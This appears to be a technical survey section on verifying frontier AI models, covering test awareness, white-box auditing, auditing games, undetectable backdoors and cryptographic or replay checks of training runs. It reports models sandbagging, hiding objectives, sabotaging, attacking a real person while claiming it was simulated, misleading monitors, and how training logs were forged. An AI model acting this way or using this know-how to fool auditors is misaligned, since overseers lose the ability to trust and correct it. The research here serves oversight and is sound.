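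A model can also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without realising that the test is about its own conduct. It may then do things that it would not do to real people, which could make it look worse than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret.

AISI's researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated, and the reasons it gave often did not support that conclusion. One was that the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Testers can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had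 been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### Training that teaches a model to pass

Ajeya Cotra raises a related problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether an AI company's training simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks the company publishes.

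A developer could game a behavioural test without being dishonest. For example, a developer might notice that a model misbehaves in simulated offices and train it on thousands of them until it stops. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in settings that look like the developer's simulations. Either way, it would earn the same reward during training and the same score on a similar benchmark. Testers can't tell which it learned by writing new questions if the new test looks like the old ones.

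Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it. Published transcripts would let readers see, for example, whether a model refused because an action was harmful or because it had noticed the test, but not what the developer rewarded during training. AISI's researchers say they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the models they investigated.

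Verifiers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real material, as AISI did when it replayed an actual run. But GPT-6 Astra still recognised the simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of their analysis of the replays. Realism can also be dangerous: the July test affected real people because it was connected to the internet, which AISI no longer allows as standard. Safer tests usually have to simulate more of the world, which gives the model more chances to detect the test.

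Checking samples of real use avoids the problem of an artificial setting, but the verifier still has to recognise bad behaviour. Many developers use another model to monitor transcripts because there are so many of them, and a plausible excuse can mislead that model. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions seem justified. A verifier who relies on such a monitor should test it on transcripts of known misbehaviour, including some in which the model gives a convincing but false explanation.

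## What access to the weights adds

A model that recognises a test without writing about it may show signs of this in its activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for such signs in Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, but its activations suggested unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. A verifier using an API could have found only the lower figure. However, activations are hard to interpret, and in several experiments auditors with access to them still reached the wrong conclusion.

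### What a verifier does with the weights

A verifier with the weights can run the model on any text and record its activations. There are thousands of these numbers for every token, so people rarely read them directly. Instead they often train a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations into a single score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

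score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. To look for dishonesty, the verifier can tell the model to play an honest character in some examples and a dishonest one in others, then compute the values of w₁ to wₙ that best separate the two sets. If the probe later gives high scores to the model's answers on a safety test, the model may be deceiving the tester. But the probe may also have learned some other difference between the two sets.

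A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features without needing labelled examples. Many of these features become active on a recognisable topic, such as government regulation. The verifier can also change the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic suppressed the activations in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview that are linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

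Gradients help a verifier search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The verifier chooses an unwanted output, such as the opening words of a harmful answer, and calculates how small changes to each token of the prompt would affect the probability of that output. A program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process. This search is much faster than guessing, but it won't find a trigger that has no effect until every character is right.

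The verifier can also fine-tune the model. Training on a few correct examples may reveal an ability that the model hides or refuses to use.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made a model that secretly tried to please reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They did this in three stages:

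1. They trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these biases. It then exploited the others too, so it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Someone using the API could notice that the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, but asking the model did not reveal why, and the fourth team could not search the training documents that explained it.

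The result does not show how much the weights contributed, because the winning teams also had the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to an AI investigator. Tools for interpreting activations and for searching the training data were both key to its success. The investigator found the objective in 13% of single runs, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this challenge to develop the investigator, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

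The API team might have done better with a less restrictive interface. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about "the assistant" instead of replying as the assistant, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 30 samples have a 97% chance of containing at least one clue. This method works without the weights, but it needs an interface that accepts raw text, which many chat APIs do not offer.

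It also fails on some models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and found that the method almost never worked once they had trained the model to hide its aim. A sparse autoencoder still picked out a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. But the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

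### Finding models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests. One, Cedar, imitated a smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. The remaining three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits that might look suspicious.

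In their first 160 person-hours, the auditors could read activations but not fine-tune the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar. A deception probe had given Cedar high scores, but probes also reacted to an honest model's double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained a model on a single correct answer written by a stronger model and repeated the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. But the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, where a later experiment raised its score by about 35 percentage points.

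Fine-tuning can also improve honest models, one of which gained 10 points on GPQA, so a rising score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. But a verifier who only wants to measure a model's capability does not need to know why its score rose. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning on examples of the test task, which brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. They caution that a model that learned to sandbag without a password might be harder to unlock. For open-ended research, a verifier may also have no correct answer to train on.

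### Comparing the tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access, as the paper classes it | Success rate |
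|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write many different prompts. Without that second model, they did no better than ordinary chat. On one of the easier groups of models, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it slightly. Steering towards honesty did badly because models often confessed to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable one might make better use of the white-box tools.

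Black-box methods can also fail completely. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. None of five fixed sets of prompts exposed this behavior until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then it appeared in at most 17% of answers.

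Audits work much better when the model is not hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to conceal it. A person reading transcripts of automated tests distinguished all three from two benign models within two hours. The automated auditor working alone flagged only one, because its summary left out clear evidence buried among thousands of transcripts.

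### When more queries can replace access

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor with less access can compensate with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, which they trained many times with different combinations of access, queries and computing power. Access meant how many of the model's layers the probe could see, and computing power meant the number of parameters in the probe. They then looked for combinations that performed equally well.

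| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 transcripts from each model |
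| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUC rises by 0.13 with one layer, then hardly at all |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUC rises by 0.17 without activations, 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Little, beyond the smallest probes | AUC rises by at most 0.035 |

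In the fairness task, queries can largely replace access to the weights. The auditor is estimating a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and so mainly needs more outputs. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave an accurate estimate.

In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer runs the model on a similar input that gives the opposite answer, and reports that answer instead. An auditor who sees only yes-or-no answers cannot detect this, because the answers contain no trace of the input that produced them. The AUC stayed at about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, however many queries the auditor made. The activations do contain such traces, especially in the layer nearest the input. The simulated auditor saw only the activations that the developer reported, but a verifier who held the weights could run the model on the original input and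 compare the answers.

Lie detection falls between the two. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the average AUC was 0.90. With activations from one layer, the probe reached 0.92, slightly higher, on only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 on 3,000. But the four models differed a good deal. From the text alone, the AUC was 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could make up for missing activations.

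These probes were trained on examples in which the system prompt told the model to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something dangerous, the average AUC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise the instruction to lie. A verifier seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how the probes would perform in a real audit.

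The exact trade-offs are unlikely to hold for a leading model. The classifiers took only five input features, and the lies came from a benchmark. The simulated auditors could not choose a question based on the last answer, as a person would, and they needed many labelled examples to learn from. The charts plot the best of 64 runs, so a typical auditor with the same resources would do worse.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

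In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape any test that runs in feasible time. One construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker modifies the model to give whatever output the attacker wants when part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. To find such an input through an API, a verifier would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The proof does not cover white-box access, because a verifier with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

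The paper's other constructions stay hidden even from a verifier who has all the weights and the training data. They apply to two simple kinds of network, random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which some weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern in it. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's output by slightly changing the input.

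A verifier could tell the altered numbers from unaltered ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For random Fourier features, the problem is called continuous learning with errors. For the ReLU networks, it is sparse principal component analysis, or finding a faint pattern in noisy data. The guarantee would fail if someone found a fast solution. The attacker also has to control the random numbers, so a verifier who supplied them and confirmed their use could prevent the attack.

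These proofs do not cover ordinary language models, whose developers train every layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to a much wider range of networks, but the developer must first obfuscate the network, rewriting it to hide how it works. A verifier could refuse to certify an obfuscated model. Less sophisticated backdoors can be easy to find. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which simple probes detected hidden triggers in language models, but they also cite evidence that training a model to behave safely can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

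Sometimes a user can avoid a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how. As a simple illustration of the principle, suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 instead of 21 when the input is 7. The user picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 12 and 19 (7 + 12) instead of 7. The model answers 36 and 57, and the difference is the correct answer, 21.

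The attacker cannot predict either of the two random questions the user asks. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, combining the two answers gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time, and the user can repeat the process with new pairs and take the most common result. This needs only black-box access, but it works only if the right answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a straight line or a polynomial, which answers to questions in English do not.

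### The security case for and against access

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British security think tank RUSI, draws on 39 experts to identify the main risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough about its training to rebuild it, or use permission to modify it to plant a backdoor. Attackers could also steal an evaluator's password or exploit an account that should have been closed. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

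Black-box access carries risks too, since a competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, therefore argue for matching protections to the kind of access instead of a blanket restriction. An evaluator would get only the access needed for the test, and only for a limited time.

Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, argues that outside evaluators should get the raw reasoning text, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune. It also proposes that outsiders get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. But this only required editing the reasoning text,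 so a developer could allow such experiments without handing over the weights.

Current practice falls far short of these proposals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues note that they could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

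Probes, gradient searches and fine-tuning can all run on the developer's computers, under the kind of secure arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe. Apollo Research suggests isolated test environments but leaves the technical details to future research. The verifier could send code and receive only the scores, which would greatly reduce the risk of theft of the weights. But a dishonest developer could run the code on a different model, so the verifier would also need a commitment to the weights and an attestation that the code ran on them.

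## Re-running or proving a training run

A verifier cannot tell from a model's weights whether the developer trained it as claimed. The most direct check is to repeat the whole training run as the developer described it and see whether it produces the same model. This is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed ways to re-run small random pieces of the training, or to prove mathematically that it followed the described procedure. So far they have tested these methods only on models much smaller than the leading ones.

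### Repeating the whole run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) lists what fully open training discloses: the training and test data, the training procedure and its settings, the network's design, and the weights. Repeating a run exactly also requires the starting weights, the order of the examples, the software versions and the seeds for every random choice. Very few developers publish all of this. The best-known exception is OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with their training data, code and checkpoints.

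The formula used earlier to check DeepSeek's figures also gives a rough price for a repeat. Suppose a model has 7 billion parameters, like some of the smaller OLMo models, and its developer trained it on 4 trillion tokens:

6 × 7 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations

At DeepSeek's rate of 340 trillion operations per second per chip, the computation takes about 137,000 chip-hours, or $275,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A university might be able to afford this once for an important model. But published estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open-weight model from Meta, range from $60 million to $120 million, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026).

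Even a verifier who pays to repeat the full training run will rarely get identical weights. The rounding differences that can change a served model's answers also affect training. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. If the verifier also starts from different random weights, the two runs end with quite different weights, and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that both results are equally valid. The verifier can then compare only how the two models behave, and a model secretly trained on a little extra data might get much the same test scores.

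Deterministic software avoids most of this noise by fixing the order of every addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight chips. Most of it comes from calculating the gradients for attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. That calculation takes 23% to 82% longer, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Larger models can slow down more, because deterministic mode cuts communication speed by 64% to 89% for some ways of splitting a model across chips. The verifier also needs the same type of chip as the developer, since different types add and round differently.

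Chips also make occasional mistakes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean roughly 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of 10 million chip-hours. A verifier who demands a perfect match will fail an honest developer whose chip flipped a bit. Excusing every such mismatch, however, would let a dishonest developer blame deliberate changes on chip errors, because a single flipped bit looks the same whether or not someone intended it.

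### Re-running random pieces

Short stretches of training are easier to reproduce, because rounding differences have less time to build up. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, based a check on this. They wanted to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it, but the same check can test a developer's account of its training:

1. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps. It also logs the settings and which examples went into each batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights.
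2. The verifier chooses some stretches of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains on the logged batches until the next checkpoint.
3. The verifier measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones, and accepts the stretch if the distance is below a set tolerance.

The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding noise, or honest developers will fail the check. It also has to be much smaller than the distance between two complete, independent runs, or almost anything will pass. How often the developer saves checkpoints affects both storage and accuracy. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving 100 consecutive steps takes 81 terabytes. Saving less often takes less space, but the stretches between checkpoints are longer and noisier, so the verifier has to allow a larger tolerance.

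Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing power as training the model honestly. Other researchers soon forged logs with less. One early attack worked only with generous settings, such as a tolerance that let the weights differ by 10% after 100 steps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) then presented attacks that worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computing power.

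The forgeries exploited two weaknesses. First, a verifier who tolerates rounding noise also accepts false steps of the same size. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that many different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance, so a pass shows only that the logged checkpoint is plausible. Second, verifiers had saved effort by re-running only the largest updates, because they expected a forged log to contain unusually large ones. A forger who knew this rule could control which updates the verifier checked.

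More fundamentally, Fang and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that producing a valid log from the finished weights takes as much work as honest training. They conclude that a provably secure version of the method requires a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Verifiers can at least keep forgers from choosing which parts of a run are checked. In SciCheck, the developer first commits to its checkpoints. The verifier then randomly picks stretches of training to check, using a number that did not exist before the commitment, such as the fingerprint of the next block in a public blockchain. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from gradient statistics, without re-running anything. Their statistical detectors caught strong tampering, but none could distinguish genuine runs from invented ones that reused real statistics, whereas re-running pieces of the training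 could.

SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trains its own reference model. The re-runs take less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the tested models had at most 500,000 parameters.

### Looking for traces of recent training

A language model gets better at predicting text it has just trained on, but the effect fades as it trains on other text. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used this to check a training log without repeating every step. If the log is accurate, each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the batches that the log lists just before it.

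This test can expose a developer who did not train on some of the declared data, because that data leaves no trace. It is much worse at detecting undeclared data that a developer added, as Liu and Sharma point out. Suppose the log lists 1,000 documents, and the developer trained on those and ten others. All 1,000 leave the expected trace, and the verifier does not know which other documents to look for.

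Su, Yao and colleagues (*OVIG*, 2026) tried a version of this test against an attacker who altered some training updates to change a model's answers to chosen questions. The attacker succeeded in 86% of cases, the same rate as with no check.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system is designed to catch added data without storing a checkpoint at every step. A sealed program runs on the developer's machine alongside the training software and does the following at each step:

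1. It takes fingerprints of the current weights, the batch the developer declares, and the optimiser's state, which is a set of running totals that the training procedure carries from one step to the next.
2. After the developer's software has performed the step, the program takes fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. It uses these fingerprints and a secret to calculate a random-looking number, which selects about 1% of steps for replay. By then the developer has already performed the step, so it cannot behave well only when it expects a check.
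4. If the number selects the step, the program repeats it from the original weights and compares the results.
5. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once.

Each record also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, which links the records into a hash chain. If a developer later edits record 500, that record's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in record 501. To hide the edit, the developer would have to rewrite and re-sign every later record, but it does not have the signing keys.

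Taking an ordinary fingerprint of every weight at every step would be slow, so the program uses a sketch, a much shorter summary of the weights. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table of random numbers with fewer columns. For example, a row of 1,000 weights might become ten numbers, each a different weighted sum of the 1,000. A cheat could leave all ten sums the same only by changing at least 11 weights in that row, so any smaller edit shows up in the sketch. The program has a better chance of finding larger edits when it compares a randomly chosen weight during a replay.

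The records also contain fingerprints of short passages from the declared batches, so a verifier can check whether a particular text was in those batches. The check works only for exact wording, and it can reveal an undeclared text only if a replay exposes the training step that used it.

At the end, the verifier calculates the sketch of the finished model and looks for it in the chain. Checking the chain takes one processor core and little memory, and the verifier does not have to train anything. The certificate does not reveal the training method.

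Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. On two Nvidia H100 chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Each measurement covered training on 100 million tokens, far fewer than a developer would normally use for a model with 2 billion parameters. The measurements show how much the system slows training, but not how well it would work over months on thousands of chips.

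The researchers tested data tampering by adding, replacing or removing training text. The system detected the change almost every time when it involved enough text to poison a model, by the estimates of earlier research. The researchers also tried to alter the finished weights without changing the sketch, but the sketch still revealed the changes. They could not make the model behave very differently on chosen texts without damaging its performance on ordinary ones.

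### How many bad steps a random check misses

Suppose a verifier replays each step with probability p, and a replay always exposes a bad step. A single bad step then escapes with probability 1 − p. If the verifier selects steps independently, k bad steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of steps replayed | Chance of catching 1 bad step | 10 bad steps | 100 bad steps | Bad steps needed for a 95% chance |
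|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |

In a run of 100,000 steps, 299 steps is only 0.3%, so checking 1% of the run is very likely to expose a developer who cheats throughout. But the chance of detection depends on the number of bad steps, not the amount of bad data. A single step in a large run may contain millions of tokens, and if the developer puts all its undeclared text into one step, a 1% check has only a 1% chance of catching it. Liu and Sharma's tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. Concentrating it has a limited advantage, though, because a single step normally changes the weights only slightly.

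The formula also assumes that a replay reveals every bad step it covers. Suppose a developer changes 10% of the weights in a way that affects neither the sketch nor the optimiser's state. In Training Witnesses, a replay would find the change only if the one weight it compares exactly is among that 10%. The chance of catching each bad step falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the developer would have to make about 3,000 bad steps before the chance of detection reached 95%.

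A developer who cheats could restart the run each time a replay exposes the cheating, until a run passes. Training Witnesses therefore gives each run a single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. This may penalize an honest developer whose run crashes, so a verifier would need a rule for restarting from a recorded checkpoint.

A verifier can also replay a fixed number of stretches instead of a fixed share. If a fraction s of the stretches is bad, checking m stretches at random will catch at least one bad stretch with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ. When 1% of stretches are bad, 299 checks give at least a 95% chance of catching one, however long the run is.

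### Who does the replaying

In Training Witnesses, the replay runs on the developer's own machine, so the certificate is only as reliable as the sealed program. The developer controls everything else on that machine, including the training code, the data and the memory. Liu and Sharma scrambled the program's code to make it hard to understand, and they assume that the developer cannot alter it, imitate it or extract its secrets. They did not carry out a full professional security audit. In a small trial, the AI model Kimi K3 tried to forge a certificate and had not succeeded after eight hours, but a determined developer would have much longer. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the scrambled code and provide stronger security, but it would run more slowly.

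OVIG, the system from Su and colleagues, has outsiders re-run parts of the training when a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and commits to all of them when it finishes. A random draw then selects some of the intervals, and each member of a committee re-runs them. The company passes if most members accept its work, so the customer has to trust that a majority are honest.

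Proof-of-Learning compares weights, but OVIG compares gradients, because training software often limits the size of its updates, which can make a dishonest change hard to see in the weights. The committee calculates the gradients at the end of each interval twice, once from the company's checkpoint and once from its own. OVIG also checks the whole distribution of gradient differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few numbers. To set the allowed differences, the researchers ran honest training on ten types of chip and tripled the largest differences they found.

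In tests, OVIG detected every attacked interval that it re-ran. The attacks included leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with less precision and altering the input data. An attacker who knew the rules never changed the answers it targeted when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. The same attacker always succeeded against a Proof-of-Learning check that compared overall distances between weights, in tests on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals, even when its limits had been calculated for other data or settings.

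Su and colleagues report that re-running 5% of the intervals with a committee of five added 14.3% to the computation. Saving a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps reduced the storage for a million-step run from about 90 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But these figures are for fine-tuning only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimiser's state, and their method lets the committee see the training data.

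The perfect detection rate applies only to intervals that the committee re-runs. A million steps make 500 intervals, of which the committee re-runs 25, so a single bad interval has a 95% chance of not being checked. To make up for this, OVIG requires a deposit, which the company loses if it fails a check. In the paper's example, a deposit of about $490 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when the committee checks 5% of intervals, and about $2,440 when it checks 1%. A company paid to plant a backdoor might gain far more by cheating, so the deposit would have to be much larger.

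### What a matching replay means

A matching replay shows that the developer followed its declared recipe, but the recipe may still be harmful, so someone still has to examine the data and the code. For example, if the declared dataset contains poisoned documents, every step that uses them will replay correctly. The training that Marks and colleagues used to give a model a hidden objective would also replay correctly, because the certificate checks how the weights changed and not what the model learned.

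A replay can also confirm that the developer used random starting numbers supplied by the verifier, which would rule out one kind of backdoor described earlier. But it provides no evidence about any run the developer left out of its records.

### Proving the training with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it followed a training recipe without revealing the data or the weights. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods prove the entire process, from the committed data and a random seed to the final model. Proving training is much harder than proving that a model produced a single answer, because training takes a long time, often involves random choices and carries its state from one step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*).

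The proof of each training step has to cover processing the text, calculating the gradients and updating the weights, including every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

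The first practical proofs of training covered logistic regression, a simple statistical model. A later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. According to Liu and Sharma, another system, zkDL, can prove an update to a network with 10 million parameters in less than a second. But Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times as large. Even at one second per step, proving a million steps would take more than 11 days.

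Light fine-tuning takes less computation to prove because it trains only a small add-on to the model. VeriLoRA still needs the four minutes per step mentioned earlier for a model with 13 billion parameters, so 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. Another system, VFT, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips and can combine the proofs into a single certificate for the whole run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a released model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset the developer had committed to. A verifier could still ask whether anyone had tampered with the starting model.

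In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid proving each training step by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer first commits to the weights, so it cannot train the model on the texts the auditor then chooses. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. These times do not depend on how long the training took, because the proof does not cover how the developer trained the model. The proof also covers a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

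### A design for the largest models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed a system that combines proofs with random checks, and estimated its costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and an exact description of a training step. During training, the developer's chips publish fingerprints of some intermediate results at every step. An independent device also fingerprints the data travelling between the machines, so that the developer cannot invent consistent records of training that never happened.

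The auditor then picks a step. The developer re-runs it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct and match the published fingerprints. For most of the large multiplications, the auditor checks 4,605 numbers. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor has a 37% chance of finding an error. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, whereas earlier systems prove a whole-number approximation.

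The paper estimates that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the software deterministic. That estimate excludes the proofs. Proving one full step would require about 26 trillion equations, which would take 1,024 chips about seven hours at the paper's assumed speed of a billion equations a second. An auditor could therefore check only a tiny share of the steps.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a working prototype would take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The one they consider most likely to force a redesign is proving the gradient calculations of a complete language model using the chips' own arithmetic, which nobody has done yet. Their first goal is a model with just one million parameters. The design doesn't yet cover models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token.

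| Method | Largest model | What the researchers checked or proved |
|---|---|---|
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 parameters | Random stretches of complete training runs |
| zkDL | Tens of millions | Training steps for image-recognition networks |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Training of all the weights, over 100 million tokens |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion | Fine-tuning of a small part of the model |
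| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | Single steps of light fine-tuning |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | The finished model's score, not its training |
| Network fingerprints and proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion | Nothing yet; the size is a design target |

### Signed records and trusted hardware

A developer can provide weaker evidence with much less effort by signing a record of each stage of its work. The team that filters the data signs a statement containing fingerprints of the files it received and the files it produced. The training team does the same for the data it used and the checkpoint it saved, and so on until release. A verifier can follow the fingerprints from the raw data to the finished model and notice if someone has swapped a file between stages. But the fingerprints will still match if the training team used an extra file and left it out of its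 statement.

With trusted hardware, a chip attests that a specific program produced the checkpoint from specific data, so the verifier doesn't have to rely on the team's word. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but Su and colleagues warn that AI programs running on such chips can still be attacked through the hardware or the host computer.

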